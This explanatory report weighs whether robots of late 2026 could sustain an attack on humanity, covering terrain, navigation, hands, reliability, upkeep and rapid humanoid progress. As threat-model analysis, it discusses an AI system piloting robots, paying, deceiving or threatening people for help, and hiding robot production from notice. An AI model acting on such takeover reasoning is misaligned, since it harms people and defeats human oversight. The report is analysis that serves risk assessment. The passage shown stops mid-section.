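# Could Today's Robots Sustain an Attack on Humanity? Rough Ground, Physical Action and Self-Maintenance

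## What a sustained attack would require, and how a robot senses and moves

A robot is a machine that takes readings from sensors, computes a response and carries it out with motors. Armies, factories, delivery companies and laboratories all use robots, and AI programs control more and more of what these machines do. This report asks whether robots as they exist in late 2026 could carry out a sustained attack on humanity, meaning one that continues for weeks or longer against people who resist. Unlike a single strike, such an attack would require robots to be recharged, repaired and replaced.

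Informed people give very different answers. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, forecasts that ground robots will support infantry for the foreseeable future and seldom replace it. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AI systems could overpower all of humanity without having bodies, since they could operate robots remotely and recruit human allies. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions, so both could be right. RAND discusses the machines on the battlefield in 2026, while Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, running in hundreds of millions of copies.

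Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts similarly disagree about how likely this is because they disagree about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it.

Some of the dispute is about engineering, though, and would remain even if everyone shared the same assumptions. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about the humanoid robots that companies already ship. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, leans towards thinking that the robots' main shortcoming is their brains. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, thinks their bodies also fall well short, especially the hands, and wear out too fast.

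### Three outcomes, and who gives the orders

"An attack on humanity" can mean at least three things. A mass-casualty event kills a great many people and may then be over. The defeat of organised human resistance means that armies, governments and improvised militias can no longer mount a defence. This is close to Karnofsky's use of "defeat", which means that everyone is killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Extinction means that no humans remain.

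It is easy to confuse the case for one of these with the case for another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for a lesser harm does not carry over to a greater one. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and people live all over the planet in very different circumstances. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

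What the robots would have to do depends heavily on the outcome being considered. A mass-casualty event might need them to work for only an afternoon. Defeating organised resistance would take much longer, but the attacker could still rely on human labour. Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while depending on people for key physical tasks. Extinction would remove that labour, so AI systems that killed everyone before they could run their own power plants and factories would stop running too. An attacker indifferent to its own survival could accept that, but it would still face a problem Vermeer raises, which is that something would have to keep working to reach the survivors once society had started to collapse.

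It also matters who directs the robots. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined futures in which all or almost all humans die by who intends the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, individuals, an AI system, or nobody. For robots, the useful distinction is between a state, a small group and an AI system acting on its own, because their resources would differ so much. A state has factories, mechanics, trained operators and stores of spare parts. A small group can buy or hijack machines and change their batteries, but it has no production line to replace the ones it loses. An AI system might have any number of copies to plan and pilot, but it could do physical work only through its robots and any people it could pay, deceive or threaten.

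These cases can overlap when people start a war intentionally and machines keep it going. In the war between states that Critch and Tsimerman imagine, commanders hand their drone fleets to AI systems with fixed rules for retaliation, and leaders then cannot easily stop the escalation.

### The five requirements

Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction by any means: the objective of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to get human help and stay hidden, and the ability to keep operating without people. The list applies to attacks using missiles or chemical plants as well as robots. A sustained attack by robots has five requirements that are more specific, all physical or nearly so.

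The machines would have to cross the ground. A delivery robot that rolls easily along a pavement stops at a flight of steps. In *Robot Apocalypse*, the cartoonist and former NASA roboticist Randall Munroe thought that even a raised rubber threshold in a doorway would trouble many laboratory robots. Outdoors, the machines would face unstructured terrain, which is ground that nobody built or mapped for machines, such as scree, mud, forest, rubble or snow, and people trying to escape would have good reason to go there.

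Attacking robots would have to find a route to their targets and then identify them. Being able to walk well is not enough. In *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026) observe that a person with no experience can steer a legged robot through complicated places by remote control. They conclude that the bottleneck is deciding where to move.

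The robots would have to handle objects, including turning door handles, lifting crates and plugging in cables, or depend on someone else to do it. Lee gives the example of picking something up without crushing it, which takes exactly the right amount of force. Most people can do this with an egg without thinking about it.

The robots would have to keep working while people tried to stop them. A robot vacuum cleaner does a decent job in the flat of someone who wants it to work, but anyone who doesn't can stop it by shutting a door or turning it upside down. People under attack would block roads, jam radio links and shoot, and they would notice which of these worked.

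The machines would also need power, repair and replacement. A family car lasts for years because filling stations, garages and parts factories support it. Lee describes a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week, so the whole machine has to go back to the factory. This upkeep is ordinary logistics while people do it, but if they didn't, it would require what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machines to maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

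An attacker can sometimes make up for a weakness in one of these with a strength elsewhere. A human pilot can steer a robot that navigates badly, but the defenders can attack the radio link between them. A drone can fly over mud, but it soon has to land.

### Kinds of machine, and who steers them

Most military ground robots, known as unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), run on wheels or tracks. According to RAND, wheels and tracks are popular because they are mechanically simple and cheap, and spare parts are available. But they sharply limit the terrain a vehicle can cross, while a soldier on foot can climb, jump and wade.

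Robots can instead move on legs. The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) explains that legs let a robot step over obstacles and climb stairs, and that they also serve as a suspension. Most legged robots are either quadrupeds, which have four legs, or humanoids, which have two legs and usually two arms.

Four-legged and two-legged robots differ mainly in how they balance. A robot is statically stable as long as the point on the ground directly below its centre of mass stays inside the shape that its feet mark out. A quadruped can lift one foot and keep that point inside the triangle formed by the other three, so it can stop in mid-stride without falling. Modern quadrupeds often move too fast for this and balance dynamically, by constantly correcting their motion. A humanoid depends on dynamic balance, which makes both walking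 and handling objects harder, and it has fewer legs to recover with when it stumbles. But it takes up little floor space, its arms reach a large area, and it suits buildings designed for people.

Flying drones avoid the problem of rough ground, but according to Frey and colleagues, they have short operating times and difficulty handling objects while in the air. A drone could reach a house quickly, but opening the door and searching the cellar would be harder.

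Any of these machines can be teleoperated, which means a person makes the decisions and controls the robot from a distance over a radio, satellite or cable link. The link is the weak point, because jamming, bad weather or a hill can interrupt a radio signal. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but its length limits how far the robot can travel from its operator, and an explosion or rough ground can cut it.

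Autonomy means that the robot's own programs make the choices. It comes in degrees, and robots described as autonomous often do less on their own than the word suggests. RAND notes that the autonomous functions of current military ground robots mostly handle specific jobs, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen, while a person still drives. Fully autonomous driving takes a great deal of computing. Engineers can put the computer on the robot, which makes each machine more expensive and complicated, or they can put it elsewhere and send the results over a link that can be jammed.

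Jamming also matters for Karnofsky's scenario, because an AI system that steers robots by radio from a distant data centre is as vulnerable to it as a human pilot doing the same. Frey and colleagues say that combat and underground work both demand a lot of autonomy because radio links there can fail or carry too little data.

### Sensors and control layers

An autonomous robot has to measure both its own body and the world around it. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial measurement unit measures how fast the body is turning and accelerating. Software combines these signals to estimate which way up the robot is and how it is moving. Some robots also have sensors in their feet that register contact with the ground or measure its force, which helps them detect a slip.

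Robots sense their surroundings mainly with lidar and depth cameras. Lidar sends out laser light and uses the reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. A depth camera adds a distance to each part of an ordinary colour picture. Both give the robot the shape of the ground, so that it can plan where to put its feet. But Miki and colleagues point out that a method that relies only on shape often misjudges hazards such as tall grass, water and mud, and that the risks of thin ice, deep mud and loose gravel are hard to tell apart without touching the surface. Engineers have experimented with touch-sensitive skin for robots, but it wears out quickly and is awkward to fit, so few machines have it.

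Between the sensors and the motors sit several layers of software that run at different speeds. Frey and colleagues give typical rates:

| Layer | Cycles per second | Time for one cycle | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | about 200 to 1,000 | 1 to 5 milliseconds | sets the current or torque in each joint |
| Locomotion | about 50 to 200 | 5 to 20 milliseconds | places the feet and keeps the balance |
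| Scene understanding, planning and navigation | below 30 | more than 33 milliseconds | interprets the surroundings and chooses a route |

The bottom layer has to be fast because feet hit the ground hard. When a quadruped runs, the ground can push back with up to three times the robot's weight. Older electric motors spun quickly but produced little torque, or turning force, so engineers added heavy gearing, which left the joints stiff and easy to damage on impact. Newer legged robots use wide, flat motors with light gearing, and the joints yield when something pushes on them. The torque at such a joint is close to a simple product:

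torque ≈ motor constant × gear ratio × current

The controller can therefore set a force by setting a current, with no separate force sensor in the joint.

One level up, a program called the locomotion policy controls the legs. It takes in joint readings, body motion and the shape of the terrain, and outputs a target position for each joint. The motor controllers then move the joints towards those targets. Engineers usually train the policy in simulation. Locomotion policies typically have fewer than 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), whereas large vision and language models have billions and would struggle to run fast enough to stop a fall.

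Large AI models are used in the slowest layer. One example is ROAM, a system that Miki and colleagues built on a four-legged ANYmal robot. The robot carries six stereo depth cameras for close range, a lidar on top for longer range, cameras front and rear, and a satellite positioning receiver. Every ten seconds, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, processes the camera images and returns labels such as "path" or "grass", each with a risk between 0 and 1. Six times a second, a faster program estimates how likely each label is for every pixel and averages the risks, weighted by those likelihoods. If path has a risk of 0.1 and grass 0.5, a pixel that is 70 percent likely to be path and 30 percent likely to be grass gets a risk of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22.

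The robot marks these risks on a height map of the ground around it, eight metres on a side and divided into four-centimetre squares. A navigation policy reads the map ten times a second and sets a speed and a rate of turn, which the locomotion policy converts into steps. The robot waits ten seconds for each new set of labels, and in that time a locomotion policy would run between 500 and 2,000 times at the rates Frey and colleagues give. The robot could also walk past a warning sign in that time, so the team added a separate sign detector that halts the robot and immediately sends the sign to the model.

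The experiments used an early, now outdated version of GPT-4 with vision, running on OpenAI's servers. The robot reached it through a router with a mobile-phone SIM card, so ROAM needed a network connection to interpret the scene even when nobody was steering. The design allows it to fall back on lidar and depth cameras alone, and Miki and colleagues expect that smaller models will eventually run on the robot itself. Until then, a ROAM robot that lost its connection could still walk around solid obstacles, but it would get no new labels identifying a flat surface ahead as a lake.

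## The case that today's robots could not sustain an attack

Sceptics hold that robots break, fall over, get stuck and run out of power so often that they could not keep fighting people without human help. The best-known popular version of this view is *Robot Apocalypse*, which Munroe wrote in the early 2010s. Munroe had concluded from years of working with robots that "Robots never, ever work right". In the thought experiment, there is no new technology, and every existing machine attacks people blindly with whatever equipment it has.

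### Every machine at once

Most laboratory robots in Munroe's story charge at the door and fall over. Those that get through turn up hours later in nearby bathrooms, attacking paper towel dispensers they have mistaken for humans. Factory robots are stronger, but they can't leave their spot on the floor, so people only have to walk out of reach. Most parked cars have no way to find people and are more likely to hit trees or telephone poles.

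Cars already on the road would do more harm. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year at an average of about 30 miles an hour, or 100 billion hours of driving. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that puts roughly 11 million cars in motion at any moment, which Munroe rounds to ten million. Drivers could still resist with the steering wheel and the parking brake, so Munroe expects a heavy toll but not a decisive one. Military drones would also be dangerous until they ran out of fuel and missiles.

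Munroe made an exception for nuclear weapons. People have to turn the keys, but computers carry the orders and warnings, and false ones might persuade some people to launch. But the explosions would produce electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics, including any computers the attacker needed afterwards.

Several of these details are out of date. Some cars can now find their way. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, has a licence to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Robotaxis from Amazon's Zoox have no steering wheel for a passenger to grab. Military ground robots are no longer mostly in storage. Ukraine has several thousand, according to BBC Science Focus' *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, and at least one model carries a machine gun. Humanoids can also run. *China is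 exploring humanoid robots for war* (Walia, 2026) reports that the humanoid Tiangong Ultra covered 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, at a competition in Beijing in August 2026.

Munroe's picture of machines that are helpless without people has held up better. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, adds that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to fix small problems in person, such as a door a passenger has left open. He also writes that four-legged robots still cannot open unfamiliar doors by themselves, which children can do by the age of four.

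Munroe's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the robots attack "blindly", though. Anyone planning an attack could wait until the drones were fueled and out of their hangars, and would not use the laboratory robots.

### Broken ground and broken links

The commentary from RAND avoids this weakness, because it concerns robots that have soldiers to plan for them and steer them. Jacob Parakilas, a research leader at RAND Europe, wrote it in April 2026, after Ukrainian robots captured a Russian position. He calls the capture a milestone but warns against reading too much into it.

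One reason to doubt that today's robots could sustain an attack is that people mostly see them in demonstrations. Parakilas writes that performing for a camera in a controlled setting is "a world away from crossing broken ground under fire". The people making a video can choose the route and film again if the robot falls. On a battlefield the enemy has usually chosen the ground, and few strongpoints have a paved approach that wheels or tracks could follow.

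The other reason is that robots are hard to control. An enemy can jam or cut a remote link. A robot that drove itself would not need one, but Parakilas uses Waymo's cars in London to show how hard self-driving is. Even with traffic laws and fairly consistent road markings, driving there is still a huge task, and a battlefield is at least as complex.

Parakilas therefore expects robots to be most useful for jobs like carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded and clearing mines. They do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, because they still need operators, but the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. This suggests that in an attack on humanity, robots could make a human army more effective but could not yet replace it.

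Giving the robots legs and arms would not remove these obstacles. In October, Parakilas (2026) argued in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* that wheeled and tracked machines are simpler and cheaper than two-legged ones and present a lower target, and that power supply and jamming still hinder sustained operations. Wu Minwen (吴敏文, 2026) names the same weak points in *人形机器人上战场*, a China Youth Daily article about humanoids on the battlefield, but is otherwise much more hopeful and expects humanoids to cope with difficult surroundings better than tracked or four-legged robots do. Ukraine's army disagrees, according to BBC Science Focus, and describes humanoids as heavy, expensive and prone to toppling over. Euromaidan Press reports in *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* that the country is paying for their development anyway, although the robots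 that succeed at its front have wheels, tracks or four legs.

All of this compares robots with trained infantry facing an enemy that has jammers and artillery, which most people lack. A machine that a prepared platoon could stop might still kill many people in an undefended town. The RAND argument is therefore much better evidence that robots could not defeat organised resistance than that they could not cause mass casualties.

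### Machines that work, but not for long enough

In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Lee's case concerns reliability and starts with a machine much simpler than a humanoid. Six years earlier, Lee had gone to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote an article predicting that they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

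Lee does not know exactly why. The hardware needed no major breakthrough. Lee's best guess is that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch earns too little to pay for much of this work.

Humanoids have further to go. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. Costs tend to fall predictably as a factory makes more of something, but reliability is harder to forecast. Lee says that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly. People tried to extrapolate to 99.99 percent, but nobody could tell how long it would take to cut failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

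Lee also expects simpler robots to beat humanoids at most jobs, with people doing whatever is left over. A robot arm fixed to a factory floor can do 90 percent of a task if somebody sets a box of parts next to it. This arrangement suits an employer, but an attacker's work would stop when people stopped bringing the parts.

Lee thinks that even if a company had a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a human, it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Lee thinks machines that could sustain themselves without people are probably even further away.

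Much of this argument assumes that robots must be profitable, but an attacker's robots might not need to be. A delivery company cannot afford a robot that breaks down every week, but an army may lose one sooner than that anyway. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could keep repairing or replacing ones that failed weekly. That would mean about 143 repairs or replacements a day. A force of a million would need about 143,000 a day, along with the workshops, the parts and something able to fit them.

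Lee has said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even ones with poor hands, would count as evidence against this view. Wu reports that Foundation, an American company with two humanoids on trial in Ukraine, plans to make 50,000 by the end of 2027. If Foundation meets that target and the robots last, Lee would have to reconsider.

### Hands and falls

Robots would need hands most for upkeep, because changing a battery or fitting a new motor takes more skill than knocking something over. Brooks has worked on robot hands for decades. He began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the argument against legs.

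In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks pointed out that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. Tesla and the humanoid company Figure hope to solve the problem by training robots on videos of people using their hands, but Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data.

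According to this argument, machine learning has had great success with speech, images and text, but only after engineers put the raw data into a suitable form. For speech, they relied on decades of work by telephone engineers, who had found which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand it. Touch has no such tradition, and nobody has learned to record, store and play it back. Yet people depend heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

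Brooks illustrates this with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see the match and feel with the rest of her hand, but she fails several times to pick one up, fumbles it into position and takes about four times as long.

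Some readers who commented on the essay were not persuaded. One mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Another suggested that robots could make up for touch with other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks replied that the woman's dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that he has no objection to other sensors. He claims that ordinary video will not be enough, which is a narrower claim than the essay's title makes. Language models also give some reason to doubt it because, as Brooks acknowledges, they became fluent without the experience of the physical world that everybody had expected them to need.

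The essay also discusses falling. Today's humanoids have stiff bodies and powerful motors, and when one starts to tip, the motors add energy to bring it upright. If the robot recovers, its legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it doesn't, the legs can swing out fast enough to injure anyone nearby. Larger robots are more dangerous. A robot twice as long in every direction has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the mass, and Brooks reckons it needs at least eight times the energy. If it simply topples, its mass also drops from twice the height, so it lands with 16 times the energy.

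Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. That danger is a good reason to keep one out of the home, but it would hardly bother an attacker. A robot that stays down after a fall would be a bigger problem. In the January scorecard, Brooks wrote that the humanoids that companies were promoting could not get up by themselves or recharge themselves, and that their batteries lasted minutes rather than hours. One good product could overturn any of these points.

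Walia, who is also a robotics researcher, thinks the mechanical problems of humanoids are "largely solved", and cites the sprint in Beijing. Brooks called earlier feats of this kind "humanoid robot theater". The robots perform on hard surfaces after practising for those conditions, and a towel on the floor could make them slip. A running track fits that description, and Walia mentions that some of the races ended in spectacular falls. Still, a machine that can run that fast must have strong motors and very quick balance control, which partly supports Cotra's view that bodies are not the main problem.

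Brooks expects progress to be slow. He writes in the scorecard that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", although it may improve markedly before then. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared two of his robot forecasts correct well before they fell due. He had predicted that no robot in service before 2028 would help elderly people with a range of physical tasks, or take a parcel from a van and put it inside the front door. He also wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home. Food delivery robots, he added, need at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out and a remote operator in case of trouble.

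Brooks grades his own predictions, and predicting that something won't happen by a certain date is easier than predicting when it will. But he made these predictions in 2018, and he says they have mostly been slightly too optimistic.

### The argument in premises

Put in order, the sceptical argument looks like this:

1. A sustained attack needs robots that meet all five requirements, from crossing the ground to staying repaired, for weeks.
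2. The robots of late 2026 cannot do this without people to steer, load, charge and mend them.
3. The attacker could not get enough of that help, or the defenders could cut it off.
4. The attacker could not build enough robots to make up for their weaknesses before anyone stopped it.
5. Robots that can do without the help are at least ten years away.

If the first four premises are true, today's robots could not sustain an attack on humanity. If the fifth is also true, the same conclusion applies to the robots of the early 2030s.

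Premise 2 is about present machines, and most of the evidence from Parakilas, Lee and Brooks supports it. Whether premise 3 holds depends on who is attacking. An AI system acting alone might struggle to find willing mechanics, but a state already employs them. If a state attacked, its robots would be one more kind of military equipment for those mechanics to maintain, and the sceptics would have shown only that the robots could not sustain the attack without human help.

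Premise 4 also applies mainly to attackers other than states. A reply to readers of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, evidently written by Lee, considers a hostile AI with a trillion dollars to spend. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the workers would figure out what they were building. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment a global war requires. A government building robots for its own army would face few of these difficulties.

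Premise 5 is a forecast, so it could be wrong even if the sceptics are entirely right about today's robots. Brooks supports the forecast with history. In *Four Time Scales*, he estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that hardware takes even longer. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway, and in 2026 self-driving cars are still a tiny share of the traffic in San Francisco.

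But those are peacetime examples. Brooks remarks that a bad enough event can sometimes speed up a technology, and his January scorecard contains one such case. Germany developed the V-2, the first ballistic missile used to deliver bombs, in the early 1940s. It first used the missile in September 1944 and launched 3,172 before the war in Europe ended eight months later.

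## The case that the limits are temporary

People who think the limits are temporary can accept almost everything that Munroe, Parakilas, Lee and Brooks report about today's robots, but they reject the forecast that robots able to manage without human help are at least ten years away. Robots have failed in public before and then succeeded at much the same thing a few years later. Today's robots may mainly lack good control software, which is easy to copy. And AI has recently improved faster than nearly everyone predicted.

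### From the Mojave Desert to a Beijing running track

On 13 March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles set off from Barstow, California, to cross 142 miles of desert. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had offered $1 million to the first team to finish within ten hours. The best vehicle covered 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014), about 5 percent of the course. *DARPA’s GRAND CHALLENGE* (2004), a defence news report from BATTLESPACE Updates, said in its headline that the race had demonstrated the "immaturity of robot technology".

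In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's winning car averaged about 19 miles an hour. Two years later, six of 11 teams finished a course through a mock city, where they had to follow California's driving rules in moving traffic. By then opinion had reversed, and driverless cars "suddenly seemed like an inevitability", as Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* recalled in 2015.

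Walking machines took longer. DARPA also paid for BigDog, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot meant to carry loads where vehicles could not go. DARPA reports that in demonstrations it ran at 10 kilometres an hour, climbed 35-degree slopes, crossed rubble and snow, and carried up to 150 kilograms. The US Marines then tried its larger successor, the LS3, and put it into storage around the end of 2015. Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper, which calls the LS3 BigDog, quotes a Marine spokesman describing "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". The quieter electric Spot carried only about 18 kilograms, compared with about 180 for the LS3, and someone had to steer it.

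The noise turned out to be temporary. Frey and colleagues explain that engineers have mostly switched from hydraulic legs, which are noisy, leaky and expensive to maintain, to electric motors. Companies sell electric quadrupeds for $30,000 to $90,000, and some of these robots inspect mines and offshore oil platforms. But the highest payload their review gives for any quadruped is 180 kilograms, about what the LS3 could already carry. Batteries also limit the commercial machines to between 90 minutes and six hours of work, or 4 to 20 kilometres.

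The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in June 2015, were the low point for humanoid robots. DARPA had organised the challenge after the Fukushima nuclear accident to encourage the development of disaster-response robots. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, which included driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting through a wall and climbing four stairs. Only a few of the 24 robots got through the course on their feet. The winner, DRC-Hubo from South Korea, took nearly 45 minutes and had wheels on its knees so it could avoid walking where possible. Its team leader told IEEE Spectrum that two-legged walking was "not very stable yet".

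Tiny changes also threw the robots off. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who had competed themselves, collected other teams' accounts in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* The winning team had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had used in practice. Another team's robot misjudged the level of the ground by four centimetres and fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up.

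Popular Science called the contest a failure, and much of the public seems to have agreed. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, wrote in Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015) that most reactions to a video of the falls included remarks that nobody needed to fear robot overlords yet. He advised readers to look at the trend instead. At the trials 18 months earlier, safety lines had caught the robots when they fell, and the teams had up to 30 minutes per task, or four hours in all. Even the Popular Science article ended by comparing the contest to the desert race of 2004, which had also looked like a fiasco.

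That comparison has held up fairly well for legged robots. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2019 to 2021, teams of different robots explored underground sites where radio often fails. Most of the finalist teams used quadrupeds, and Frey and colleagues consider the event a key demonstration that quadrupeds had matured.

They credit much of the improvement to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A walking program practises for thousands of simulated hours while its developers randomly vary the conditions, so it learns to cope with a range of bodies and surfaces. This makes it less likely to fail over small discrepancies like those that ruined runs in 2015. Engineers now use the same method to teach robots to get up after a fall.

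Humanoids improved later but very quickly. After Beijing held a half-marathon for them in April 2025, the roboticist Alan Fern said he "would have bet that none of them would finish", Smithsonian Magazine reports. Six of the 21 robots finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes. According to Fortune, it fell once, used three batteries and followed a runner with a signalling device on his back.

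A year later, the winning robot finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. Reuters' *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half-marathon, showing rapid advances* (2026) adds that the number of teams had grown from 20 to more than 100, and that nearly half the robots navigated on their own, including the first three to finish. Smithsonian Magazine (2026) reports that a spectator at both races told the Associated Press he had never imagined robots surpassing humans.

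The winner's engineers, from the smartphone maker Honor, had fitted it with liquid cooling from the company's phones. Overheating had shut down motors in some of the 2015 robots, so this is progress on a problem that matters outside racing. Balance also matters outside racing. In August 2026, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a Tiangong robot tripped over a rival lying on the track. It stayed up, steadied itself within seconds and still beat the human record for 400 metres, according to *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

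The best reply to this record is that each team had prepared its robot for one event. The half-marathon robots had a track to themselves, and the winner had been in development for a year. At the August games, most of the sprinters ran into the padded wall at the end of the 100 metres and one caught fire (Randolph, 2026, *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*). Brooks had warned after the half-marathon that people who see a robot do one thing well assume it has a human's general competence.

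Opening doors is a better test than racing of whether robots could attack people who are hiding. In 2015, DRC-Hubo stood still for several minutes before it turned a door handle, even with people directing it. The winning half-marathon time fell by more than two-thirds in one year, but by Brooks's account, opening doors is still not routine for robots after more than a decade. The race results are a good reason to doubt that robots will keep falling over, but a much weaker reason to expect every other limit to disappear as quickly.

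### Brains or bodies

Some limits might disappear quickly if, as Cotra believes, robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware. In her conversation with Lee, she compares humanoids to self-driving cars, which she thinks had the same problem. A person could already drive an ordinary car across a city, so early driverless cars mostly lacked software that could do the same.

One way to test this idea is to have a person control the robot remotely and see which tasks it still can't do. If the person succeeds at a task, the robot's body must be good enough for it, and better software could in principle do the same. If the person fails, the fault may lie in the body, the sensors or the remote link.

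Miki and colleagues reason this way when they blame navigation, on the grounds that a novice can steer their robot. They did not test this with novices, so it is hard to know how often one would succeed or on what ground. But the same conclusion is supported by an experiment in which they sent the robot along a route beside a railway, once with the AI model's risk estimates and once with every risk set to zero. The robot stayed off the rails with the estimates but crossed them and ended up in a dead end without the estimates, although its legs were the same both times. On the robot's Alpine hikes, most of the interventions the team describes also corrected a misjudged route, although a turnstile stopped it too.

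The 2015 contest was an earlier version of this test, because people made all the high-level decisions. Atkeson and colleagues had expected the robots to be the problem but came away thinking that "it is the human operators that are the real issue". The top six teams all made serious operating errors. This seems to favour Cotra, but the operators were hampered by a slow data link. Once a robot had gone through the door, DARPA cut the link to 9,600 bits a second, about the speed of an early 1990s modem, with one-second bursts of fast data up to 30 seconds apart.

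The same paper contains some of the best evidence against her view. The team's Boston Dynamics Atlas humanoid ran for hours or at most days between failures. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time, and the team regretted planning to drill with both hands. Better software could have planned around a broken arm but could not have repaired it.

Cotra and Lee still differ mainly over hands. Lee says that dancing, which is hard for people, is fairly easy for robots because it is "just physics", whereas handling objects is not. He compares the human body to a bird. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but are nowhere close to building one that uses as little energy and can land on a branch. Hands that heal might similarly require a technology that nobody has. Cotra does not claim to have settled this. She wants to know whether anyone could build a great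 robot hand for $100 million, because if so, the obstacle is cost rather than knowledge.

Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. An employer could redesign its own factory this way, but an attacker would mostly have to use doors, vehicles and tools as they are.

The answer matters because software spreads much faster than hardware. A company with a better navigation program could send it to every compatible robot it has sold, perhaps overnight. To give 10,000 robots better hands, it would have to make and fit 20,000 hands. New parts also create work for programmers. Atkeson and colleagues say a late switch to electric forearms was a big factor in their software development.

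If Cotra is right, anyone watching for danger by counting robots or factories might get little warning. Robots sold for simple warehouse work could become much more capable without looking any different. She points out that once AI systems were smart enough to control robots well, there would already be many robots for them to use.

Some robots would be easier to upgrade than others. Miki and colleagues designed their system so that any sufficiently capable vision-language model can replace the current one, which makes the top layer simple to improve. The walking program is harder to share because developers have to train it for each kind of robot, even though the same training methods work on many kinds. Some robots would also need a better computer. Sun and colleagues report that the football-playing humanoid Booster T2 takes about 100 milliseconds from recognising the goal to deciding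 whether to pass or shoot, but that it has ten times the computing power of the previous model.

### How fast AI is improving

If software is the bottleneck, the speed of AI progress matters a great deal. In November, Cotra's employer METR (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, they would grow about tenfold.

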